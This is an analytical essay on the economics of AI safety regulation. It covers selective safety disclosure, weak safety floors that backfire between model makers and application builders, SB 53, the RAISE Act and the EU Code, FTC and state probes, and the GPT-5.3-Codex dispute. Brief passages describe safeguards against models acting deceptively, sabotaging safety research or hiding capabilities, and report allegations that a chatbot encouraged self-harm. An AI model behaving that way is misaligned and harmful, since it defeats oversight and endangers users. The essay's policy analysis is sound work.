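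AI developers use such words more and more. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted terms in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. "Safe" and its variants appeared 64 times in 2022 and 687 times in 2024, while "risk" rose from 45 mentions to 386. Words related to "ethics" appeared in only 16 of the articles. These are raw counts, so part of the growth may come from OpenAI publishing more or longer articles. They also can't show whether OpenAI did more safety work in 2024, since a careless developer can write the word as easily as a careful one.

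A safety or ethics team can be a better signal if it has power. *How can we know if you are serious* argues that an ethics office with real organisational power is more than symbolic, and offers a framework for judging whether an office has it. Spence's condition helps explain why power matters. An office that only writes reports costs every company about the same. An office that can block product launches would block more of them at a careless company, so that company has more to lose by creating one. Outsiders still need a way to find out whether the office could stop a launch, because they can't tell from job titles.

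### Telling only the good news

A company can mislead people by choosing which facts to report. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines greenwashing as publicising good environmental results while withholding bad ones. One voluntary US programme let electric utilities report successful projects and leave out everything else. Participating utilities reported cutting their greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2003, although their total emissions rose. Utilities that had not joined reduced their emissions over the same period.

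Lyon and Maxwell's model covers a firm with two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly. They write that it applies to social as well as environmental issues. It also fits an AI developer that might test a system for two dangers, such as help with cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Everyone knows the chance, r, that each result is good. The developer knows each result with probability θ, since it may not have run the test. It can withhold results but not invent them, and it can prove any result it publishes.

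If the developer publishes only one good result, an activist investigates. The activist finds a hidden bad result with probability α and then imposes a penalty P. The developer faces a hard choice only when it knows that one result is good and the other is bad. It can publish both, publish only the good one, or publish neither.

Lyon and Maxwell compare the expected penalty, αP, with the most a developer could gain by hiding a bad result, which is the difference in value between a good result and a bad one. If the penalty is zero, the developer always publishes only the good result. If the expected penalty at least equals that gain, the developer never publishes only the good result. Instead, it publishes both results if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and neither if r is above that.

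In this invented example, a good result adds $10 million to a developer's market value and a bad one adds nothing. A developer knows each result half the time, so the dividing line is r = 2/3. Two developers each have one good and one bad result, but one has a good reputation (r = 0.8) and the other a poor one (r = 0.3). The table shows what investors think the two results are worth after each kind of report, less any expected penalty.

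| Developer and expected penalty | Publishes only the good result | Publishes both | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reputation, no penalty | $16.7 million | $10 million | $13.3 million |
| Good reputation, $10 million | $8 million | $10 million | $12.7 million |
| Poor reputation, no penalty | $11.8 million | $10 million | $3.5 million |
| Poor reputation, $10 million | $3 million | $10 million | $3.5 million |

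Without a penalty, both developers publish only the good news. A penalty makes the developer with the poor reputation publish everything, but the one with the good reputation then publishes nothing. Investors already expect good results from it, so announcing one adds little, while admitting a bad one would do it a lot of harm. Its silence is also believable, because it may not have run the tests. Lyon and Maxwell say such firms "clam up". The penalty stops the exaggeration but also reduces what the public knows.

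In the model, the remedy is to make sure firms know their own results. If the well-regarded developer knew each result 90% of the time, investors would suspect that its silence concealed bad news. Silence would be worth only about $5.7 million, and the developer would publish both results. But the developer gains nothing in the model by learning more, since knowledge only makes its silence look worse. A rule that punishes exaggerated safety claims therefore works better alongside a duty to run the tests, because a developer may otherwise prefer not to run them.

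Some evidence from other industries fits the model. Lyon and Maxwell cite research showing that after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters. This matches the prediction for firms with poor reputations under heavier scrutiny, although length is a crude measure of candour. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) describes a closer measure: whether companies publish many unimportant indicators and leave out the important ones. The research found that scrutiny from civil society and the spread of transparency norms affect how likely companies are to do this.

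Lyon and Maxwell take the firm's environmental performance as given and study only what the firm reports. Their model therefore can't show whether the threat of exposure makes a firm cleaner or an AI developer safer.

### Why a state might tolerate empty promises

*Fugazi regulation for AI* (Papyshev and Chan, 2024) offers an economic explanation for why governments accept vague promises that carry so little information. The paper uses "fugazi", slang for fake, to describe regulation made up of vague moral principles that no one can enforce and that come with no means of putting them into practice. Such principles make ethics washing easy, because a company can endorse them without changing anything.

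In their microeconomic model, this approach is justifiable when a government cannot tell harmful uses of a technology from harmless ones. The case is stronger if some companies might adopt ethical practices anyway. The approach is most appealing early in a technology's development, when officials are uncertain but optimistic about it.

A simple calculation, which is not Papyshev and Chan's, shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a harmless use of AI is worth 5 to society, a harmful one is worth −10, and the government can't tell them apart. It can ban everything, which is worth 0, or allow everything under vague principles. If 20% of uses are harmful, allowing everything is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 per use, which is better than a ban. If 40% are harmful, it is worth −1, and the ban is better. If the principles persuaded half of those harmful users to switch to harmless uses,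 the value would return to 2. A government that could identify the harmful uses and ban only those would do better in every case, getting 4 per use when 20% are harmful and 3 when 40% are.

The explanation therefore supports tolerating ethics washing for a limited time, while the government learns. But the government learns very little from vague principles, because careful and careless companies both endorse them, so it may go on tolerating ethics washing long after it had planned to stop. With incident reports and powers to inspect companies, it could tell the careful from the careless and end its tolerance on time.

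### Putting a price on misleading safety claims

Under consumer protection law, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including a developer's misleading claims about safety, even where no AI law applies. On 30 September 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before.

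Two weeks later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. These are compulsory requests for evidence, much like subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. With both, investigators can compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time. In Lyon and Maxwell's terms, this raises the chance that someone finds a hidden bad result.

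On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but didn't name them (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The demands are requests for evidence, not findings that anyone misled consumers.

Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. Almazora reports that the company also warned in its prospectus that it could face claims for negligence, consumer protection violations and failure to warn. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered CBS News's questions when the investigation became public, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

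Eight states made similar accusations when they sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands. Arkansas alleges that OpenAI told users ChatGPT was safe while knowing of serious risks, including that the chatbot had encouraged self-harm. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

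In its lawsuit over allegedly misleading safety claims, Arkansas wants OpenAI to pay $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. To deter the careless developer in the signalling example, the expected penalty has to exceed $10 million. If the state had a 10% chance of winning, the fine would have to exceed $100 million, or 10,000 violations at the basic rate. The developer of a popular chatbot would easily pass that number if every misled user counted as a violation, but probably not if every advertisement did. Very large sums are possible in such cases, as Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the eight states sued, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and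 lied to adults*.

Lyon and Maxwell's model suggests that developers, particularly those with good reputations and incomplete testing, may respond to such penalties by advertising safety less. Laws that require disclosure, such as SB 53, limit this response. In October 2026 the federal government's AI task force, which the FTC's chair helps lead, also announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately.

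Penalties make claims more informative only if they fall mainly on false ones. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Curi writes that the government's focus on the company appears to confirm the warning. The evidence is weak because OpenAI received the same kind of demand for documents and people at other companies must also testify. But if developers came to expect an investigation for speaking about safety at all, true claims would become as risky as false ones, and careful developers would have as much reason as careless ones to keep quiet.

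## How a weak rule on application builders can lead model makers to cut safety

A company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes usually starts from a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT. The model maker has already spent money on general testing and safeguards, and the application builder adds clinical checks, human review and error monitoring. Since the builder knows best how clinics use the product, a legislature might make the builder alone responsible for reaching a minimum level of safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that such a rule can make the product less safe even when both firms obey it, because the model maker may cut its own safety investment by more than the builder adds.

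In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published by Fast Company Middle East, Benjamin Laufer compares the problem to food safety. If a law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but required nothing of large suppliers, the suppliers might relax their quality controls because every restaurant would have to do a final inspection. The article summarises the version of the paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, whose two main findings match those of the 2025 version.

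### Two firms and one product

The game has four steps. The regulator announces safety floors, which may apply to the model maker, the builder or both. The model maker raises safety to some level. The builder raises it further. Finally, the firms sell the product and split the revenue, with a share δ going to the model maker. If either firm walks away instead of investing, both earn nothing.

The mechanism is easiest to see when safety is the only thing the firms invest in, as in an early draft of the paper. Call the model maker's contribution x and the builder's y, so that the product's safety is x + y. Customers pay r for each unit of safety. Costs are quadratic, which means that a firm that doubles its contribution pays four times as much. The profits are:

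- Model maker: δr(x + y) − c₀x²
- Builder: (1 − δ)r(x + y) − c₁y²

The builder moves last, so backward induction starts with its choice. Each extra unit of safety brings the builder (1 − δ)r and costs it 2c₁y, so it stops at y = (1 − δ)r/(2c₁). It adds this amount regardless of how much the model maker has done. The model maker knows this and stops at x = δr/(2c₀).

When r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally, each firm adds 0.25 to safety, so total safety and revenue are both 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 on safety and makes a profit of 0.1875.

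### A floor just below current safety

Now a regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49 and holds only the builder responsible. The rule looks harmless because the firms already reach 0.5.

Before the rule, cutting its investment to zero would have lowered the model maker's profit. The builder would still have added only 0.25, so revenue would have halved, and the model maker would have lost 0.125 to save 0.0625. Under the rule, the builder has to make up the whole shortfall or leave the market. It stays because its half of the revenue (0.245) slightly exceeds the cost of adding 0.49 by itself (0.2401). The model maker now gives up only 0.005 in revenue to save 0.0625, so it invests nothing. Its profit rises to 0.245, while the builder's falls to about 0.005.

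Safety drops by only 2% in this case, but a lower floor can reduce it more. The model maker gains by cutting whenever half the floor exceeds 0.1875, that is, whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor just above that level reduces safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the model maker keeps investing and nothing changes. At 0.5 or more, the rule can't backfire because the builder has to meet the floor to sell anything.

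The table shows what the same profit formulas imply for several combinations of floors.

| Floor on model maker | Floor on builder's finished product | Model maker adds | Builder adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
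| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.3 | None | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor that applies only to the builder does raise safety. At a floor of 1, the model maker invests about 0.29, the least that keeps the builder from pulling out, and takes all the profit. Above a floor of 2, the two firms can't both break even, so there is no product.

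A floor on the model maker alone can't backfire, because the builder still adds its usual 0.25. California's SB 53 places its duties on the makers of the largest models, so it doesn't create this danger. A small second requirement can also keep a rule on builders from backfiring. With a floor of 0.49 on the product, the regulator could require the model maker to contribute at least 0.24, slightly less than it contributes voluntarily, and the model maker would no longer gain by cutting safety.

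This analysis assumes that the builder obeys the rule. At a floor of 0.49, it earns 0.005 by obeying. If it added only 0.25 and falsely claimed to comply, it would earn 0.0625 before any penalty, so it will lie unless the expected penalty is above about 0.058. If it lies, safety would be 0.25, half the level without a rule. A model maker that foresaw the lie would go back to investing 0.25 itself, so safety falls this far only if the model maker trusts the enforcement too much.

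### Other ways of dividing the revenue

Laufer and colleagues prove that, if costs are quadratic and the market already rewards some safety, then for every split that gives both firms a share, some weak floor backfires. This happens because the builder normally stops adding safety while it is still making a profit, so a rule can make it add more before it leaves. A builder facing a floor θ can add up to √((1 − δ)rθ/c₁) without losing money, and near the unregulated level of safety this is always more than it would add by choice. In the example, it adds 0.25 by choice and could add up to 0.5.

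If the regulator sets the floor just below the level of safety the product would have without regulation, the model maker can shift a sizeable amount of safety work to the builder with little effect on the product's safety and therefore on its own revenue. This argument fails only if one of them gets no share of the revenue. A model maker with no share invests nothing in safety anyway, and a builder with no share has no profit to absorb the extra work.

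The revenue split affects how many floors are harmful. With a 20% share of the revenue, the model maker cuts its safety investment only if the floor is above 0.45. With a 60% share, that threshold falls to 0.35. A model maker that keeps more of the revenue invests more without a rule, so it can save more by stopping.

The firms might also renegotiate once they learn about the rule. The proof in the early draft allows this and assumes they choose the split that maximises their combined profit. At a floor of 0.49, the model maker then gets 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88%. The firms choose such an uneven split because it forces the model maker to do half the work. With so little revenue, the builder would leave if it had to do most of it. Each firm adds 0.245, and the model maker earns about 0.37 while the builder earns nothing.

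A builder would be unlikely to agree to that without a side payment. If the firms instead chose the split that left them equally well off, the builder would get about 75% of the revenue and do all the work. Each would earn 0.125, a third less than without the rule. Safety is 0.49 in both cases.

Renegotiation helps at lower floors. At a floor of 0.4, firms that maximise their combined profit would reduce the model maker's share to 40%, just low enough to keep it investing, and safety would stay at 0.5. By the same calculation, only floors between about 0.44 and 0.5 would still backfire, and the largest possible loss of safety would shrink from a quarter to about an eighth.

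### Floors that make both firms better off

The last row of the table shows the paper's second main result. When the regulator requires 0.5 from the model maker and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third, from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both firms gain even though a rule only takes options away from them.

They can't reach this outcome by promising each other to invest more. Suppose both promise to add 0.5 and the model maker does so. The builder, which invests second, earns 0.25 if it also adds 0.5 but 0.3125 if it adds only 0.25, so it breaks its promise. That leaves the model maker with 0.125, less than it would have earned by investing its usual amount. The model maker expects this, so it doesn't keep its promise either. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each firm does what is best for itself, and both end up worse off than they could be.

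The rule solves this problem by making the promises binding. Economists call this a commitment device. Each firm would pay up to 0.0625 to have the rule, which gives firms one reason to ask for regulation.

Safety floors benefit both firms only if they are fairly well chosen. Laufer and colleagues prove that raising the model maker's floor slightly above its voluntary contribution, and the product's floor by twice as much, benefits both firms however they split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. Much higher floors eventually cost the firms more than they bring in.

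A better contract might achieve the same result without a law. Laufer and colleagues note that their finding may show that simple revenue sharing is a poor arrangement for these firms. The builder could, for example, promise to pay a penalty if it fell short of 0.5. But both the model maker and a court would need some way to check the builder's safety work.

### Adding performance

In the main version of the game, each firm can invest in performance as well as safety. Better performance may lower, raise or not affect the cost of safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak floor on the builder can backfire in every such game where costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in both qualities without a rule. This covers all cases where the two kinds of work help each other or don't interact, and those where they interfere only mildly. The printed theorem puts the harmful floor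 just below the model maker's own contribution, but this appears to be a slip, since the argument needs a floor just below the safety of the finished product.

They also solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer, combining 507 pairs of floors with 98 ways of dividing the revenue. They then let the firms pick the division that maximised the sum of their profits, the product of their profits, or the smaller profit. Under each bargaining rule, some weak floors backfired and some stronger pairs benefited both firms. The highest combined profit came with floors of 0.5 and 1, the same as in the simple example.

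All of the games use the same costs and customers, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. They show that bargaining doesn't prevent backfiring in one market, but they can't show how common backfiring would be across real markets. The proofs establish that harmful floors exist under broad conditions, but Laufer and colleagues leave the size of the harm to future work.

They acknowledge other gaps. Their proofs cover one builder, and they don't know how competition among several would change the results. They also leave open what happens when costs aren't quadratic. In the game, builders can only add safety, but in practice fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular use) can weaken its safeguards. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer cautions that the analysis doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

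The game's further assumption that safety is a single number may matter more, because it means the builder's work can fully replace the model maker's. But as Laufer's article points out, a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses that it inherits from the underlying model. If regulators tested only what the builder can fix, the product could pass with those weaknesses in place, and the harm would be greater than in the game. But if customers noticed the weaknesses, a model maker that stopped looking for them would lose sales, so it would have a reason to keep looking.

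For a floor to backfire, customers must also be willing to pay for safety, because otherwise the firms have little safety investment to cut. If customers in the example paid a tenth as much for safety (r = 0.1), the firms would reach a safety level of only 0.05 without a rule. Only floors between 0.0375 and 0.05 would then backfire, so almost any floor a regulator might choose would raise safety. The danger is therefore greatest for everyday faults that customers care about, such as errors in medical notes, and smaller for harm to strangers.

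### A market where a weak floor changes nothing

Tsoy finds no backfiring in the market with one model maker and several competing builders. Accidents in this market cost the builders money, and training on more safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. A builder's cost for each unit it sells is a + b/N^β, where N is the amount of safety data behind its version of the model, b is the part of the cost that data can reduce, and β is how quickly more data reduces it. The builder's own data counts in full toward N, but the model maker's n data points count only as n^ρ, with ρ below 1, because general data suits each application less well.

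The builders compete by choosing how much to sell, and prices fall as total sales rise (Cournot competition). A builder with lower costs sells more and earns more. If a builder loses profit A when its unit cost rises by one, and each data point costs it λ, it buys data until N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), making up whatever the model maker has left undone.

In an invented example, β = 1, ρ = 1/2 and there are ten builders. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. Accidents cost each builder 400/N, and a data point costs a builder 4. Each builder therefore wants N = 10, because any more data would save it less than the data costs. Using AI saves each builder 100 before it pays for accidents, safety data and the model.

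The basic model counts as one data point. If its maker does no further safety work, each builder buys nine more points for 36, bears 40 in accident costs, and nets 24. If the model maker spends 48, at 2 per point, to raise n to 25, its data counts as five points. Each builder then buys only five more for 20 and nets 40. N is 10 in both cases, so the model maker's work saves the builders money without making their products safer.

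The model maker gets part of this saving through its fees, which Tsoy sets using Nash-in-Nash bargaining. Each builder negotiates separately with the model maker, taking the other deals as given, and the two divide the gain from their deal according to bargaining power. With equal power and a flat subscription, each builder pays the model maker half its gain, plus the cost of running the model. If the model maker spends 48 on safety, each of the ten fees rises from 12 to 20, a total increase of 80.

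Tsoy's Proposition 6.1 covers a safety floor on the finished product. A floor of N = 8 changes nothing here because the builders would make up any shortfall to 10 even without a rule, so the floor gives the model maker no new power over them. At a floor of 12, each builder buys seven data points instead of five, and the model maker still invests 25. At a floor of 30, safety data and accidents would cost each builder more than the 100 it saves with AI, so the builders stop using the model.

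Proposition 6.2 covers a floor on the model maker. If the regulator requires n = 36, the model maker's data counts as 6 and each builder cuts its own purchases to 4, so safety stays at 10. The products become safer only if the floor exceeds 100.

Such a floor can still save the firms money overall. At n = 100, they spend 248 between them without a rule. With the floor, the model maker spends 198 and the builders buy nothing. The model maker wouldn't spend that much voluntarily, because it would pay another 150 and recover only 100 through higher fees. Under the rule it loses 50 and the builders together gain 100. In both Tsoy's analysis and that of Laufer and colleagues, then, a well-placed rule can help the industry, although the model maker in this example would oppose it.

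Tsoy also considers making the model maker share the builders' existing liability for accidents. Safety investment and profits stay the same, because the model maker passes the cost on through higher fees. In Laufer and colleagues' game, by contrast, the outcome depends heavily on which firm the rule addresses.

### Why the two analyses disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues using simplified quadratic costs and not directly modeling competition or the bargaining process. Competition is probably not the main cause, because in Tsoy's approximation a builder's safety investment doesn't depend on how much its rivals invest, and competition only changes how much the builder gains from lower costs. The difference in bargaining is more basic. Even when the firms in Laufer and colleagues' model negotiate, they settle the split before either invests, whereas Tsoy's firms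 negotiate fees after the model maker has invested.

Two simple single-builder calculations, which are in neither paper, help separate the effect of costs from the effect of bargaining. The first keeps the quadratic costs from the original example but changes the payment. After the model maker invests, the firms agree on a flat fee equal to half of what the builder will have left after paying for its own safety work. The builder now keeps any extra revenue in full, so it adds 0.5 to safety. The model maker adds 0.25, so safety without a rule is 0.75.

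Suppose the regulator then sets a floor of 0.7 on the finished product. If the model maker invested nothing, the builder would spend 0.49 to reach the floor and have 0.21 left, so the model maker's fee would be only 0.105. If the model maker invests 0.25 as before, it receives a fee of 0.25 and earns 0.1875 after costs. It therefore keeps investing, and the rule doesn't backfire.

The second calculation does the reverse, combining costs like Tsoy's with a revenue split that the firms fix in advance. Each firm receives $50 million from the product and loses $36 million/N to accidents, where N is the product's units of safety. A unit costs the model maker $1 million and the builder $9 million. Without a rule, the model maker buys six units and the builder buys none. The model maker then spends $6 million on safety and loses $6 million to accidents, for a total of $12 million.

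A floor of 4 on the builder then lowers safety from 6 to 4. If the model maker stops investing, the builder has to spend $36 million to reach the floor, but it still makes $5 million and stays in the market. The model maker's only cost is $9 million in accidents, so stopping leaves it $3 million better off. If the firms instead bargained over a flat fee afterwards, the model maker would bear half of that $36 million through a lower fee, and it would keep buying six units of safety.

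| | Firms fix the revenue split before investing | Firms bargain over a flat fee after the model maker invests |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic costs, as in Laufer and colleagues | Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49 (floor of 0.49) | Safety stays at 0.75 (floor of 0.7) |
| Costs like Tsoy's | Safety falls from 6 to 4 (floor of 4) | Safety stays at 6 (floor of 4) |

In these examples, the outcome depends on the payment arrangement, not the shape of the costs. A weak rule backfires when the model maker can shift work to the builder without paying for any of it. If the model maker's fee depends on the builder's remaining profit, the model maker bears part of the cost of that work.

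Bargaining late doesn't always prevent a weak rule from reducing safety. If the firms in the first calculation bargained after the model maker had invested, but over shares of revenue instead of a flat fee, safety would be about 0.55 without a rule and 0.5 with a floor of 0.5. A builder that gives up part of each extra dollar of revenue adds less safety than would be best for the two firms together. The rule forces the builder to add more, and the model maker responds by investing less in safety itself.

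Neither paper uses data on real contracts, so it is hard to say which arrangement is more common. A partnership that shares revenue for several years, covering models that don't exist yet, resembles the one Laufer and colleagues study. A builder that can negotiate its subscription after seeing the finished model is closer to Tsoy's case. Small builders may pay a list price. If the model maker doesn't lower that price when a rule raises builders' costs, it bears none of the increase unless some builders leave. A new rule could also backfire for a while in a market that normally works as Tsoy describes, because existing contracts would fix the fees until renewal.

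Even without settling the question, a regulator could combine a floor on builders with a requirement that the model maker keep contributing what it does now. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, that requirement would be a floor of 0.25, which prevents the cut in safety. In the invented version of Tsoy's market, it would be a floor of n = 25, which changes nothing and adds no cost. The hard part would be measuring the model maker's contribution, since it could describe the same safeguards every year while shrinking its budget for testing them.

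## Rules that let developers write their own standard

A legislature that wants AI developers to keep up their safety work has to define that work. California, New York and the European Union leave much of that definition to the developer's own safety framework. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California after the veto of SB 1047, called their version of this approach "trust but verify".

When a rule lets developers write their own standard, each developer decides how much to promise as well as how much of the promise to keep. Even a rule that makes every developer keep its promises will achieve little if those promises are modest.

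### What the rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, protection against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

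The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law sets no standard for any of them, so one company can set its threshold for dangerous hacking ability far higher than another does. A company could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, those summaries are confidential because lawmakers removed them from the public disclosure rules in late amendments.

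A developer may also rewrite its framework at any time. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can weaken a commitment before explaining why.

New York's RAISE Act will similarly require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to Davis Polk. The governor had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". To address this, the amended Act follows California's law, which leaves most of the specifics to developers. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

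The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model makers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework and submit it to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code has stricter requirements than SB 53 for the framework's contents. The framework must cover four named risks, the same four as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and divide them into measurable tiers. Before releasing a model, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company still proposes the limit on acceptable risk, but the AI Office can challenge it.

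| Rule | What the framework must contain | Who enforces it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer's approach to ten topics | California's Attorney General | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | New York's Department of Financial Services has broad powers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code | Four named risks, measurable tiers and reasons for accepting the remaining risk | The European Commission, through its AI Office | AI Act duties began in August 2025 and enforcement powers in August 2026 |

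Other American states are moving the same way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. A developer might prefer to write one framework for all these places. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California's final law allows something like this only for incident reports, and only if the federal rule is at least as strict as the state's.

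### How much a developer will promise

A simple model shows how penalties affect what a developer writes in its framework. Let z be the size of its promise, from 0 for no commitments to 1 for a full programme of tests, safeguards and pauses. The developer gains trust worth 10z − 5z² million dollars, so the first commitments add more trust than the last ones. A developer that promises more also has more to break, so its expected penalty is qF × z, where q is again the chance that someone catches a breach and F is the penalty for breaking a full promise.

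As the developer promises more, trust rises at a rate of 10 − 10z and expected penalties rise at a rate of qF. The developer raises its promise until the two rates are equal, at z = 1 − qF/10. Without penalties, it promises everything (z = 1). If qF is 4, it promises 0.6, and if qF is 10 or more, it promises nothing.

So far, the developer breaks whatever it promises. Suppose it could keep a full promise for $6 million, or part of one for a proportionate amount. If the expected penalty is $4 million, breaking the promise is still cheaper, so the developer promises 0.6 of a full promise and does no safety work. If the expected penalty is $8 million, keeping the promise is cheaper, so the developer bases its promise on the $6 million cost, promises 0.4 of a full promise, and keeps it.

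Tougher enforcement raised this developer's safety work from 0 to 0.4, while its promise fell from 1 to 0.4. Someone who compared only the documents would see the weaker promise and conclude that enforcement had made the developer less ambitious. Raising the expected penalty only from 0 to 4 would have weakened the framework without making anything safer.

A developer that breaks a large promise can do more safety work than one that keeps a small promise. For example, a developer that promises a full set of safety work and does half of it does more than one that promises 40% of that work and does all it promised. A broken promise can also be useful because it gives employees and journalists a standard to hold the company to.

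Many developers would do some safety work anyway. Suppose a developer's level of safety work would be 0.5 without any rule. Promising that much adds no burden, and at an expected penalty of 8 it promises only 0.5, because the burden of promising more would outweigh the extra trust. The law then turns existing practice into a legal duty without changing it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes a similar point about SB 53, much of which codifies practices that large companies "already claim to follow". The legal duty may still prevent backsliding, but only if a developer can't easily rewrite the promise.

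A required minimum can raise what a developer promises. The table shows what happens if the law requires a promise of at least 0.7 from the developer in the earlier example, which would do no safety work voluntarily.

| Expected penalty for breaking a full promise | Promise without a minimum | Safety work | Promise with a minimum of 0.7 | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
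| $4 million | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| $8 million | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The minimum increases safety only in the last row, where the developer would lose more by breaking its promise. With weaker enforcement, the minimum leads to a more impressive document but no safety work. If the minimum is above 0.8, this developer would lose more by keeping its promise than it would gain from being trusted, so it would rather make no promise, even if that meant leaving the market.

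SB 53 requires developers to cover a minimum list of topics but sets no minimum level of commitment. Its low fines put it nearer the middle row than the last row. The EU Code comes closer to setting a minimum level and is backed by larger fines.

### An ambiguous promise: GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when critics first accused a company of breaking it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and made it the first OpenAI model rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. At this level, the framework requires special safeguards in case the model misbehaves, for example by acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's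 new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber ability could also work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

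Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to The Midas Project. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also found an inconsistency in OpenAI's safety report. OpenAI says in the introduction that it is activating the safeguards, but concedes on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

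The framework's wording matters more under SB 53 than it did when the framework was voluntary. The law's exemption for good-faith statements doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. If a court read the clause as the critics do, OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading might reduce the penalty but wouldn't clearly excuse the breach.

No court has had to decide the question. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has since announced no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex. Hirst and Hossain reported in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* that the office had planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new laws.

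The Attorney General's later actions against OpenAI grew out of the July attack on Hugging Face. The office announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The lawsuit that followed on 16 November cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its cover. These older laws allow the state to ask for more than a fine. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

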